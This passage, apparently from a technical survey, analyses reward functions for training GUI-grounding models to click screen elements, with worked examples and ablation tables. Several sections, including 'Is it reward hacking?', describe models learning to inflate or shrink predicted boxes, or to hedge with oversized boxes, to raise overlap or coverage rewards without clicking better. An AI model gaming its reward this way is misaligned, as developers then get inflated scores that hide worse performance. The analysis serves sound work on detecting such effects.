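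Zeng and colleagues' bonus of 0.5 gives no such guarantee, because their distance part also ranges from 0 to 1. Consider a search bar 600 pixels wide and 30 high on the example screen. A click inside the bar, 280 pixels to the right of its centre, earns 0.28 + 0.5 = 0.78. A click directly above the centre, 5 pixels beyond the top edge, misses the bar but is only 20 pixels from the centre, and earns 0.91. The miss earns more than the hit, so training would push the model away from a click that works. This cannot happen with the small settings button, but search bars, text fields and menu rows often have this shape. Measuring distance to the bar's edge instead of its centre, or raising the bonus to 1, would fix the problem.

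Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LPO*, give no bonus. They resize every screenshot so that its longer side is 1,000 pixels, and score each click as

*location reward* = max( 0, 1 − *d*/1000 ),

where *d* is the distance in pixels to the labelled point. The reward is 0 if the model chose the wrong type of action. Because of the resizing, a fixed maximum of 1,000 pixels amounts to scaling by the screen. Taking the labelled point to be the centre of the button, C is 31 pixels away on the resized image and D is 260, so the four clicks score 1.00, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.74.

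The next table compares these rewards, with each click's advantage in brackets. The GUI-C² row uses the distance to the edge and the same illustrative *σ* as before. Li and colleagues only subtract the mean to compute advantages, but this row also divides by the standard deviation so that it is comparable with the others.

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss | 1.00 (+1.00) | 1.00 (+1.00) | 0.00 (−1.00) | 0.00 (−1.00) |
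| SE-GUI | 2.00 (+1.00) | 1.93 (+0.90) | 0.92 (−0.51) | 0.29 (−1.39) |
| FDC-Ground | 1.50 (+1.07) | 1.31 (+0.72) | 0.77 (−0.29) | 0.10 (−1.50) |
| UI-AGILE | 2.00 (+1.49) | 1.04 (+0.34) | 0.00 (−0.91) | 0.00 (−0.91) |
| GUI-C² | 1.00 (+0.95) | 1.00 (+0.95) | 0.37 (−0.51) | 0.00 (−1.39) |
| LPO, location part | 1.00 (+0.75) | 0.98 (+0.52) | 0.97 (+0.45) | 0.74 (−1.72) |

Under LPO's location reward, C gets a positive advantage even though it misses the button, because D is so much worse. The other rewards avoid this in the example, but a bonus does not prevent it in every group. Zeng and colleagues found the problem common enough that they discarded such clicks before each update (see "Checking whether the reward favours wrong clicks").

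Hu and colleagues reason that people usually click where there is something to see, so they multiply the location reward by a score for the visual detail around the click. They divide the screenshot into small windows, matched to the patches in which the model processes images, and compute the entropy of the pixel brightness in each. Entropy is near 0 in a blank window and high in one full of text or icons. A click's score is the entropy of its window divided by the highest entropy of any window on the screen.

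Close to the target, this second score can easily outweigh the first. The location reward falls by only 3% between A and C, so C would earn more than A if the window around C had just 4% more entropy. This could happen if the button is plain and the label beside it is not. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may favour busy regions that can't be clicked. They suggest that future work measure errors relative to each element's size, which would help with small icons.

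### Tests of the parts

SE-GUI provides the clearest evidence that partial credit for misses can help. Yuan and colleagues trained with a hit-or-miss reward and with their distance reward, using both their original data and a filtered set. The table shows percentage accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by type of software.

| Data and reward | CAD | Development | Creative | Scientific | Office | Operating system | All |
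|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, hit or miss | 14.6 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 40.1 | 42.6 | 14.3 | 27.1 |
| Original, distance | 20.3 | 30.8 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 54.3 | 25.0 | 31.3 |
| Filtered, hit or miss | 14.8 | 31.1 | 35.8 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 25.5 | 35.8 |
| Filtered, distance | 36.4 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 47.6 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 40.0 |

The distance reward added 4.2 points on both datasets, so the gain is less likely to come from a lucky run. Filtering the data added about twice as much, 8.7 points, with either reward. But accuracy on creative and scientific software fell with the distance reward on both datasets.

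Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra signal early in training, when most clicks miss. That fits the rise on CAD software from 14.8% to 36.4% on the filtered data. It fits less well with the original data, where office software gained the most despite already having the highest score. The filter may also have favoured the distance reward. It removed prompts that the starting model always solved but kept those it never solved, and a model trained with a hit-or-miss reward learns nothing from those prompts until its first hit.

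Lian and colleagues tested only the effect of rewarding clicks nearer the centre, since misses earn nothing with or without their graded reward. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they report that the graded reward improved the ScreenSpot-Pro score by 10% and that cropping improved it by 12.4%. These appear to be relative gains, which would mean roughly 3 and 4 points, given the final score of 37.9%. Both gains were slight on ScreenSpot-v2, where the starting model was already good. The result is some evidence against the worry that rewarding central clicks wastes training, at least on small targets.

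Hu and colleagues tested the two parts of LPO on Multimodal Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks. The table shows how often, in percent, the model picked the right element on tasks, websites and domains new to it.

| Training | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 60.3 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| + entropy reward | 56.7 | 56.3 | 61.2 |
| + location reward | 62.7 | 61.6 | 64.2 |
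| + both | 64.3 | 64.4 | 65.2 |

The location reward alone improved results by 0.4 to 2.4 points. The entropy reward alone made the model worse at finding the right element, as expected, since it ignores the instruction, but it added 1.0 to 2.8 points when combined with the location reward. With the entropy reward alone, the score for choosing the right operation on new tasks rose from 57.4 to 74.6, although only the location reward checks the type of action in LPO's formulas. This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because either that check stayed in place when the rest of the location reward was removed, or some of the improvement comes from the reinforcement learning stage and its data rather than from the reward.

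## Scoring a predicted box by overlap, and controlling its size

Some models answer with a box even though the agent will click only its centre. In *GUI-G1*, for example, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) prompt their model for the coordinates of a box and use its centre as the click point. This practice comes partly from work on ordinary images, where overlap is the usual measure, as Lian and colleagues note. The method carries over easily because datasets for clicking also come with labelled boxes.

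Other systems use the size of the box. The model in *AdaZoom-GUI* outputs a click and a box separately. If the box is small, the software enlarges the area around the click and prompts the model again. On ScreenSpot-Pro, this raised the score from 61.6% to 70.6%. On ScreenSpot-v2, where screenshots have a lower resolution, zooming in every time lowered the score from 94.3% to 91.6%, while zooming in only when the box was small gave 94.5%.

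The box can also be a task in its own right. About 35% of the supervised grounding examples in *BiGrounder* ask for a box.

### Measuring the overlap

Box rewards usually start from IoU, the area where the predicted and target boxes overlap divided by the area of their union. The union's area is the sum of the two boxes' areas minus the overlap. IoU is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for a box that does not overlap the target. A continuous IoU reward equals the IoU. A thresholded one is typically 1 if the IoU is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

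The box reward in *InfiGUI-R1* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is IoU / 0.7 up to an IoU of 0.7, and 1 above that, so that small deviations are not penalised. *GUI-G1* describes the *InfiGUI-R1* reward as the sum of a hit reward and an IoU reward, but *InfiGUI-R1* lists the two separately, with the hit reward for predicted points and the IoU reward for predicted boxes.

The table shows these rewards for six boxes around the settings button, which is 100 pixels wide and 40 high.

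| Predicted box | Centre | IoU | IoU at least 0.5 | InfiGUI-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | hit | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right size, 3 pixels too far right | hit | 0.94 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right centre and height, twice as wide | hit | 0.50 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Right size, 45 pixels too far right | hit | 0.38 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Right centre, half as wide and half as high | hit | 0.25 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Right height, 240 pixels wide from the button's left edge | miss | 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 |

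Under continuous IoU, the last box gets a higher reward than two boxes whose centres hit, even though its own centre misses. The threshold of 0.5 prevents this. If a box's centre is beyond the right edge of the target, its right half lies entirely outside the target, so less than half of the box overlaps the target. The union includes the whole box, so the IoU is below 0.5. The same is true for the other three edges. A thresholded reward therefore never rewards a miss, but it also gives many hits no reward.

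This reward has only two values, so it produces uniform groups, as the hit reward does. For this reason, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for existing models, recommends the continuous version. In its test run on RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that describe objects in them, the IoU rose from 0.321 to 0.881 by step 44. It then fell to 0.790 by step 84, so the last checkpoint was not the best.

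The guide also warns that if a model writes a right edge that is smaller than the left edge, the box gets a negative area and the reward becomes meaningless, unless the code treats negative widths and heights as zero. The overlap needs the same check. For example, a predicted box of the right size might start 50 pixels beyond the right edge of the settings button and 50 pixels below its bottom edge. The two boxes do not touch, but unchecked code computes an overlap of −50 × −50 = 2,500 square pixels and an IoU of 0.45.

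### Boxes that shrink and boxes that grow

Zhou, Dai and colleagues tested how the hit reward and the continuous IoU reward each affect a model that predicts boxes. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 300 examples from each of three domains (mobile, web and desktop), with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. They applied the hit reward to the centre of the predicted box. During training, they measured accuracy, IoU and relative box size on ScreenSpot. Relative box size is the width plus the height of the predicted box, divided by the width plus the height of the screenshot. For the settings button, it would be 140/3000, or 4.7%.

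| Reward | Accuracy | IoU | Box size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | rose | fell later in training | fell |
| IoU | fell | rose | rose |

The model ended up drawing boxes smaller than the targets with the hit reward and much larger than the targets with the IoU reward. A penalty on large boxes alone would not correct the shrinking, which people often leave out when they describe these results. The experiment used one small model and 900 examples, and the paper reports the results as curves, so the directions of the effects are clearer than their sizes.

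Zhou, Dai and colleagues attribute both trends to how GRPO compares sampled answers. A larger box can score higher under the IoU reward because it overlaps more of the target, while a smaller box can score higher under the hit reward because it covers the core of the element.

### When a larger box earns a higher IoU

If the centre is exactly right, the best size is the true size. A larger box pays only when the centre is off. Suppose that the predicted box has the right height, but its centre is too far right by half the target's width. If the box is *k* times as wide as the target, with *k* no more than 2, the overlap is *k*/2 target widths and the union is 1 + *k*/2, so

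*IoU* = *k* / (2 + *k*)

A box of the right width gets an IoU of 1/3, one twice as wide gets 1/2, and one half as wide gets 1/5. At twice the right width, the box already covers the whole target. Widening it further only adds area outside the target, so the IoU falls as 1/*k*, where *k* is the box's width divided by the target's. A box three times as wide as the target scores 1/3, the same as a box of the right width.

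In general, the best box reaches just to the far edge of the target, so if its centre is off by *e* pixels, it is 2*e* pixels wider than the target. The table shows this for the settings button.

| Centre too far right by | IoU at the right width | Best width | IoU at the best width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.82 | 120 pixels | 0.83 |
| 25 pixels | 0.60 | 150 pixels | 0.67 |
| 50 pixels | 0.33 | 200 pixels | 0.50 |
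| 70 pixels (a miss) | 0.18 | 240 pixels | 0.42 |

A model cannot know its own error in advance, but drawing a box wider than the target can still raise its average IoU. For a target 100 pixels wide, if the horizontal error is equally likely to be anything up to 100 pixels, the best fixed width is about 160 pixels, which raises the average IoU from 0.39 to 0.43. If the error is at most 50 pixels, the best width is about 117 pixels and the gain is only 0.01. So the incentive to draw large boxes is strongest when the model's errors are large relative to the target, as they often are with small icons.

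This explains why the boxes grow, but growth alone would not lower accuracy, since a box can expand around a fixed centre. Accuracy can fall because the IoU reward includes no check on the centre. In the earlier table, the 240-pixel box that misses gets 0.42, while the half-sized box with a perfect centre gets 0.25. If both boxes appear in a group, training favours the one that misses.

### Why boxes shrink under the hit reward

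The hit reward does not depend on the size of the predicted box. Three boxes centred on the settings button, measuring 10 × 4, 100 × 40 and 1,000 × 400 pixels, all earn 1, although their IoUs are 0.01, 1 and 0.01.

If box size were unrelated to hitting, it would drift at random. The boxes shrank, so small boxes must have hit more often than large ones, or something else in training must have favoured them. One likely reason is that the model predicts the left and right edges, and the centre depends on both. Suppose the model correctly places the left edge of the settings button at 950 but is unsure about the right edge. The centre stays inside the button as long as the right edge is between 950 and 1150, so the box hits at any width up to 200 pixels and misses if it is wider. Training therefore discourages boxes that are far too large but not those that are far too small.

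Small boxes may also be associated with better recognition. A model that has found the button tends to draw a smaller box than one that has found only the toolbar around it. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces the small size together with the accurate centre.

### GUI-G1's repair

The obvious repair is to add the two rewards together. Zhou, Dai and colleagues tried this, but found that one of the two could still dominate training. They therefore added a third reward, which they call *R*Box and which compares each edge of the predicted box with the matching edge of the target. For the left edge, the score is

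*s*left = 1 − |*predicted left* − *true left*| / *screen width*

The right edge works the same way, and the top and bottom edges use the screen height. *R*Box is the harmonic mean of the four scores:

*R*Box = 4 / (1/*s*left + 1/*s*right + 1/*s*top + 1/*s*bottom)

It equals 1 for an exact box and falls as the edges move away from their places. The full reward is

*reward* = *hit* + 0.25 × *IoU* + 0.125 × *R*Box.

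With these weights, every hit gets a higher reward than every miss. A hit gets at least 1. A miss has an IoU below 0.5, so it gets less than 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25.

With *R*Box added, both accuracy and IoU improved further, and the sizes of the boxes moved closer to those of the targets. The formula makes it doubtful that *R*Box did this by controlling size, though. Take the three boxes whose centres are 50 pixels too far right, and add up the errors of their left and right edges:

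| Width of box | Left edge error | Right edge error | IoU | *R*Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 75 pixels | 25 pixels | 0.20 | 0.987 |
| 100 pixels | 50 pixels | 50 pixels | 0.33 | 0.987 |
| 200 pixels | 0 pixels | 100 pixels | 0.50 | 0.986 |

The errors add up to 100 pixels for each of the three boxes, so *R*Box is almost the same for all of them. If a centre on the border counts as a hit, the full rewards are 1.17, 1.21 and 1.25, and the box that is twice as wide as it should be still gets the highest reward.

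The hit reward probably does more to stop the box from growing, because it moves the centre inwards, and a large box no longer increases the reward once the centre is right. The IoU reward stops the box from shrinking. Shrinking the settings button's box to a single point at its centre would lower the IoU part of the reward by 0.25, but the *R*Box part by only 0.003.

*R*Box may also have helped by acting as a distance reward. For example, two boxes can be the right size but not touch the button, one 110 pixels too far right and the other 400 pixels too far right and 300 too low. Both get 0 for the hit and for IoU, but their *R*Box scores are 0.97 and 0.76. In a group where no box touches the target, *R*Box is the only part of the reward that differs between answers, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages from a small difference as large as those from a big one. Zhou,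 Dai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

When they trained with *R*Box alone, the model failed to produce answers in the right format. They suspect that the reward encouraged learning from uninformative examples, because it gives points even to very poor boxes. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a high minimum score cannot be the whole problem. The division by the standard deviation may matter more here too. For a group of the three boxes in the table, it turns differences of less than 0.0004 into advantages of about +0.4, +1.0 and −1.4, so the model would get large updates from differences that mean almost nothing.

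The final GUI-G1 model, trained on about 17,000 examples, scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Liu and colleagues' InfiGUI-R1, which started from the same 3-billion-parameter model, scored 87.5% and 35.7%. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of *R*Box, because the two models also differ in training data and algorithm. GUI-G1 answers without reasoning first, and its training weights small targets up to three times as heavily as large ones.

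### Scoring the centre and the size separately

Another approach is to give the centre and the size their own penalties. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) divides each error by a tolerance *τ*, in pixels, and raises it to the fourth power:

*E* = (*centre x error*/*τ*)⁴ + (*centre y error*/*τ*)⁴ + 0.5 × (*width error*/*τ*)⁴ + 0.5 × (*height error*/*τ*)⁴

*reward* = 0.8 × *e*^(−*E*) + 0.2 × *IoU*

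The report gives size errors half the weight of centre errors, and keeps the IoU part to encourage the right shape. *BiGrounder* uses the same reward with a tolerance of 6 pixels, but only for tasks that ask for a box. Here is what it pays on the settings button:

| Error | Centre off sideways | Width wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 6 pixels | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 10 pixels | 0.16 | 0.20 |

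A size error has half the weight of a centre error, but because of the fourth power, it needs to be only 19% larger to have the same effect on *E*. The reward is also far stricter than a click requires, since a centre 10 pixels off is still 40 pixels inside the button. *BiGrounder* counts an answer as successful only if its reward is at least 0.9. A box of the right size passes if it is 3 pixels too far right but fails if it is 4 pixels off.

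The tolerance is the same for every target, so 6 pixels is a large error on a 16-pixel icon and a trivial one on a search bar. *BiGrounder* also tried tolerances of 2 pixels, which made rewards vary too much, and 10 pixels, which did too little to separate good boxes from mediocre ones. Both judgements come from reward curves during training, which do not show how the tolerance affects accuracy.

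This reward penalises size errors directly only when the box is nearly right. Once the centre is more than about 10 pixels off, the first part is practically zero and only 0.2 × IoU remains. Since GRPO ignores the scale of the total reward, a group of only such boxes gets the same advantages as under plain IoU, and larger boxes can again score higher. This problem should matter less for *BiGrounder*, which begins reinforcement learning after supervised training on millions of examples, than for a model that starts with inaccurate predictions.

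### Is it reward hacking?

Zhou, Dai and colleagues call both the shrinking and the growth of the predicted boxes reward hacking. The term fits the growth better, because the goal was to click the right element and accuracy fell while the IoU reward rose. But the developers had chosen a formula that measures box overlap rather than clicking, and the model got better at overlap without exploiting any loophole in the code.

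The shrinking is harder to call reward hacking when the agent uses only the box's centre. Accuracy rose, as intended, and a tiny box gives as good a click as an exact one. The falling IoU shows that the boxes matched the elements less closely, but the reward did not measure that match.

An inaccurate box size becomes a fault if something else uses the box. In *AdaZoom-GUI*, boxes that are too small would trigger needless zooms, and boxes that are too large would prevent useful ones. Even there, a rough size may be enough. Li and colleagues zoom in when the predicted box covers less than 3% of the screenshot. The settings button covers about 0.2%, so its predicted box could have up to about 15 times the correct area and still trigger the zoom. Their model also scored lower on ScreenSpot-Pro when the crop size depended on the predicted box size (43.8%) than when every crop at a given stage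 kept a fixed share of the image (46.4%).

A box can also mark the region to crop. Li and colleagues argue that strict IoU rewards then produce crops that are too tight, so a small error cuts off the target, while rewards for covering the target produce crops that are too large. The same kind of reward can thus make boxes larger or smaller, depending on what the box is for. Gaussian coverage rewards can also inflate boxes (see "Using Gaussian point and coverage rewards").

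### Predicting a point instead

If nothing uses the box's size, the simplest remedy is to have the model predict a point instead. A point has no width or height to shrink or inflate, so the hit reward covers everything the model outputs. Zhou and colleagues do this for MAI-UI. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) trains one model for many visual tasks, using IoU for tasks such as object detection, where the box is the answer, and the hit reward for clicks. In *GuirlVG* (2025), predicting a point with a hit reward did better than predicting a box (see "Testing one reward against another").

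A system that needs both a click point and a box can have the model predict them separately, as *AdaZoom-GUI* and Li and colleagues do. An error in the box then no longer moves the click, but it can still affect training. The fall in GTA1's scores when a box reward was added suggests this. Giving the click a larger weight reduces the risk. If a hit earns 1 and the IoU part has a weight below 1, a miss with a perfect box still scores less than a hit with a box that doesn't overlap the target.

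## Using Gaussian point and coverage rewards

*GUI-G2* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines a distance reward with an overlap reward and softens both by replacing the hard border of each box with a Gaussian, which is highest at the centre of the box and fades in every direction. A point reward scores the centre of the predicted box, and a coverage reward scores how well the whole box matches the target in position and size.

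### Turning a box into a bell curve

A Gaussian in two dimensions needs a centre and a spread (standard deviation) for each direction. The centre is the centre of the box, and the spreads are fixed fractions of its sides:

*σ*ₓ = *α* × *width*, *σ*ᵧ = *α* × *height*

Tang and colleagues set *α* to 0.5. The spreads for the 100 × 40 settings button are then 50 pixels sideways and 20 pixels up and down. A larger element gets a wider curve, because a click can land further from its centre and still hit it.

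The point reward is the height of the target's curve at the centre of the predicted box. If that centre is off by Δ*x* and Δ*y*, then

*point reward* = *e*^(−½ [(Δ*x*/*σ*ₓ)² + (Δ*y*/*σ*ᵧ)²])

A true Gaussian density also has a factor of 1/(2π*σ*ₓ*σ*ᵧ). The point reward leaves it out, so a perfectly centred prediction earns 1. For the settings button, the factor would be 0.00016. It would have no effect under GRPO if the point reward were used alone, but here it would make the point reward negligible next to the coverage reward.

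The coverage reward converts the predicted box to a Gaussian by the same rule, then uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient to measure how much it overlaps the target's Gaussian. The coefficient is the square root of the product of the two densities, integrated over the whole plane. It is 1 if the Gaussians are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart.

For Gaussians, this sum has an exact formula, which splits into a horizontal and a vertical factor. With *σ*p for the spread of the predicted box and *σ*t for that of the target, the horizontal factor is

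√( 2*σ*p*σ*t / (*σ*p² + *σ*t²) ) × *e*^(−Δ*x*² / (4(*σ*p² + *σ*t²)))

The square root is 1 when the widths match and falls the more they differ. The exponential falls as the centres move apart. The vertical factor has the same form, and the coverage reward is the product of the horizontal and vertical factors. The full reward is the point reward plus the coverage reward, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

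If the predicted box is exactly the right size, the coverage reward is the fourth root of the point reward. It has the same shape but is twice as wide, so the predicted centre has to be twice as far off to get the same score.

### The argument from human clicks

Tang and colleagues chose the bell shape because people's taps cluster around the centres of elements and thin out towards the edges. They found this pattern in Android in the Wild, a large dataset of recorded phone use. Their fitted curve has a mean of 0.111 and a standard deviation of 0.429. They also cite Fitts' law, but it relates the time a pointing movement takes to the target's distance and size, and doesn't measure how good an off-centre click is.

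The text does not give the unit of the 0.429, so it is hard to compare with *α*. If 1 means the full width of an element, the fitted curve implies that about a quarter of taps miss sideways, which seems too many. If 1 means half the width, about 2% miss, but the matching *α* would be about 0.21, less than half the value used.

A bigger problem is that the curve describes where taps land, and a reward should reflect how useful they are. People aim near the middle with imprecise fingers, so taps near the edge are rarer, but they open the settings just as well. A model doesn't use a finger, and it can write the wrong coordinates because it misjudges a position or because it has picked the wrong element. Tang and colleagues found that 63 of their model's 82 failures on ScreenSpot-v2 were on icons, and concluded that the main obstacle was understanding what things on the screen mean, rather than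 locating them precisely.

If imprecision were the reason for the reward, a more natural choice would be the probability that a click still hits after a random nudge. If the nudges had a standard deviation of about 10 pixels in each direction, clicks A, B, C and D would score 0.95, 0.48, 0.15 and 0. This would score B, which hits, well above C, which misses, whereas the Gaussian point reward scores them almost equally.

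The human data is a reasonable source of ideas for a reward, but it is weak evidence that a Gaussian reward is right. The case for using it has to rest on how well models trained with it perform.

### What the point reward teaches

The table treats each of the four clicks as the centre of a predicted box. The last two columns add the coverage reward, assuming every box has the right size.

| Click | Point reward | Advantage | Point + coverage | Advantage |
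|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (centre) | 1.00 | +1.42 | 2.00 | +1.15 |
| B (hit near a corner) | 0.50 | +0.02 | 1.35 | +0.25 |
| C (10-pixel miss) | 0.49 | −0.03 | 1.32 | +0.21 |
| D (500-pixel miss) | about 10⁻⁶³ | −1.41 | about 10⁻¹⁶ | −1.61 |

C misses the button but still gets a positive advantage under the full reward, as it does under LPO's location reward (see "Checking whether the reward favours wrong clicks").

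**Far misses get almost no signal.** The reward is above zero at every distance from the target, but D's point reward is smaller than the smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format can hold, about 10⁻⁴⁵. Code that uses this format stores it as exactly 0. This weakens Tang and colleagues' argument that the reward gives useful feedback at any distance.

The point reward falls to 0.01 at about three spreads from the centre. For the settings button, that is 152 pixels to the side or 61 pixels up or down, but for a 16 × 16 icon it is only 24 pixels. The coverage reward for a box of the right size falls to 0.01 twice as far from the centre, which is still only 49 pixels for the icon.

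GRPO can in principle magnify such tiny differences. Suppose the best of eight answers is 250 pixels to the right of the button's centre, and the other seven are much further away. Its point reward is 0.000004 and theirs are practically zero. Dividing by the standard deviation alone would give the best answer an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single hit among seven misses gets under the hit reward. But if the code adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, the advantage drops to +0.03. How much the model learns from such a group then depends mostly on that constant.

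Tang and colleagues did see improvement on prompts where the model started far from the target. They picked ten ScreenSpot-v2 examples that the model initially got wrong and sampled eight answers to each every 200 training steps. The average distance from the target fell steadily from 290 to 150 pixels. But these were test examples, so the model can't have improved through rewards on them. It must have learned from other screenshots, where near misses and hits may have provided most of the signal.

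They also attribute the benefit to smooth gradients, and describe the edge of the box under a hit reward as a cliff where the gradient vanishes. This is misleading for GRPO, which only compares the rewards of sampled answers and never calculates how the reward would change if a click moved slightly. A sudden drop at the edge is therefore not a problem in itself. Training depends on whether the sampled answers get different scores and whether the better answers get the higher ones.

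**Some misses score higher than some hits.** Points with equal rewards form ellipses, but the target is a rectangle. With *α* at 0.5, a click at the middle of any edge earns 0.61 and a click at a corner earns 0.37. So a miss just outside the middle of an edge earns much more than a hit just inside a corner. In the example, if C moved 5 pixels closer to the button, it would still miss but earn 0.55, more than B.

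The proportions are the same for every target because the spreads scale with the box. The corner regions where a click earns less than one just past the middle of an edge make up 21% of the box. A click up to 21 pixels beyond the settings button's right edge can still earn as much as one at the corner. On a 16 × 16 icon, the same margin is about 3 pixels. Changing *α* changes the size of the difference in reward, but not which clicks earn more.

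A bonus for hits would fix this. With the point part alone, a bonus of 0.24 would be enough to put every hit above every miss. With the coverage part included, the bonus would have to be about 1.14, because a hit can have a very badly sized box and a near miss can have a well-sized one. Another option is to replace the ellipses with rectangles, as in UI-AGILE's reward.

### What the coverage reward adds

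The coverage reward depends on the predicted box's size as well as its centre. The table shows both parts for several boxes around the settings button.

| Predicted box | Centre | Point | Coverage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | hit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Right centre and height, twice as wide | hit | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| Right centre, half as wide and half as high | hit | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
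| Right size, 45 pixels too far right | hit | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.57 |
| Right size, 60 pixels too far right | miss | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.32 |
| Right centre, a tenth as wide and a tenth as high | hit | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Right height, 240 pixels wide from the button's left edge | miss | 0.38 | 0.78 | 1.16 |

This ordering is better than IoU's because it puts the half-sized box with a perfect centre far ahead of the 240-pixel box that misses, while IoU ranks the box that misses higher. When the centre is right, the coverage reward also penalises boxes equally for being too large or too small by the same factor, so a box twice as wide as the target scores the same as one half as wide.

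The reward still ranks some misses above hits. The tiny box is perfectly centred, so its click would open the settings, but it scores lower than a box of the right size that misses by 10 pixels.

### Can a model gain by drawing larger boxes?

As with IoU, a larger box can score higher when the centre is wrong, here because its curve reaches further towards the target. Suppose the predicted box has the right height and vertical position, but its centre is *e* target widths off to the side. If the box is *k* times as wide as the target, its coverage reward with *α* at 0.5 is

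√( 2*k* / (1 + *k*²) ) × *e*^(−*e*² / (1 + *k*²))

where the *e* outside the exponent is the usual constant, 2.718, and the *e* inside it is the error. For a target 100 pixels wide and an error of 200 pixels, the reward is 0.14 if the box has the right width and 0.52 if it is three times as wide. The formula is highest when *k*² = 2*e*² + √(4*e*⁴ + 1), which gives these results for the same target:

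| Centre off sideways by | Coverage at the right width | Best width | Coverage at the best width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pixels | 0.97 | 106 pixels | 0.97 |
| 50 pixels | 0.88 | 127 pixels | 0.90 |
| 100 pixels | 0.61 | 206 pixels | 0.73 |
| 200 pixels | 0.14 | 401 pixels | 0.54 |
| 400 pixels | 0.0003 | 800 pixels | 0.39 |

For small errors, the coverage reward gives much less incentive to widen the box than IoU does. When the centre is 50 pixels off, IoU is highest for a box 200 pixels wide, while the coverage reward is highest at 127 pixels and hardly changes between the correct width and 127. For large errors, widening the box raises both rewards substantially.

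A model can also raise its average coverage reward by predicting a box wider than the target, even without knowing its own error. If its horizontal errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* target widths, the box with the highest average coverage is √(1 + 2*s*²) times as wide as the target. When *s* is 2, the best box is three times as wide as the target and averages 0.58, compared with 0.45 for a box of the target's width.

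The effect is largest for small targets. If a model's clicks scatter by 30 pixels in each direction, its best box for the 100 × 40 settings button is about 109 × 58 pixels, which raises the average coverage reward only from 0.77 to 0.79. For a 16 × 16 icon, the best box is about 45 × 45 pixels, which raises the average from 0.22 to 0.35.

Larger boxes can also reduce accuracy, because size can outweigh position. A box of the right size that is 150 pixels off to the side gets a total reward of 0.34, while a box three times too wide that is 200 pixels off gets 0.52. If both appear in a group, training favours the one further from the target.

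This argument rests only on the formulas, and trained models may not behave this way. Tang and colleagues report accuracy and the distance of predicted centres from their targets, but not the sizes of the predicted boxes, which we would need to check. The effect may also be limited. The point reward doesn't depend on box size, so it keeps rewarding better centres, and as the centres improve, the best size shrinks back to the true one. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, already hit 88.8% of the targets in ScreenSpot-v2, so large errors were fairly rare on screens like those. A weaker model, or one trained on professional software with tiny icons, would gain more reward from large boxes.

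A model trained with the coverage reward may draw larger boxes to hedge. Developers can check for this by recording the ratio of predicted to target width and height during training, separately for hits and misses. If the ratio for misses rises well above 1, the model is probably hedging. Dropping the coverage reward or predicting a point instead of a box removes the incentive.

### Tests of the parts

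Tang and colleagues trained on about 100,000 examples from phones, desktops and web pages, with eight answers per prompt. Their final model scored 47.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 93.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 92.0% on the original ScreenSpot. The 24.7% improvement they report over UI-TARS-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro is relative, and equals 9.4 percentage points.

They then changed parts of the reward and measured accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2:

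| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Point and coverage, equal weights | 93.3% |
| Point 0.8, coverage 0.2 | 92.2% |
| Point only | 92.1% |
| Point 0.2, coverage 0.8 | 91.8% |
| Coverage only | 90.2% |
| Both, but nothing for a miss | 88.4% |
| Both, but the same spread for every element | 87.8% |

The point reward contributes more to accuracy than the coverage reward. Removing it lowers accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 1.2 for the coverage reward. Accuracy is highest when the two rewards are weighted equally and falls as either comes to dominate. This consistent pattern makes it more likely that the coverage reward really helps, although there is only one result for each setting.

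The larger drop, 4.9 points, came from giving misses no reward. Far misses earn almost nothing, so the benefit of rewarding misses must come mostly from fairly close ones, or from large boxes that still overlap the target's curve. The result also suggests that ranking some misses above corner hits does limited harm, because the version that gives misses nothing never does this and still did worse. A reward that gives credit for near misses and a bonus for hits might do better than either version, but Tang and colleagues did not test one.

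Using the same spread for every element lowered accuracy most, by 5.5 points. That supports scaling the curve to the target. But the result must depend on the fixed spread chosen, because a spread that suits an icon is far too narrow for a panel, and the paper does not state which spread it used.

The two lowest scores in the table are below the starting model's 88.8%, so training with those rewards appears to have made the model slightly worse. Tang and colleagues also trained with random rewards to check that improvement did not come from training alone. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell from 90.6% to 87.9% over 3,000 steps with random numbers between 0 and 1, and from 88.6% to 84.5% with a random choice of 0 or 1. The fixed-spread reward did about as well as random numbers, which is surprisingly poor because it still depends on the target's position. This may reflect the chosen spread or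 the training settings more than fixed spreads in general.

### How much do the small differences mean?

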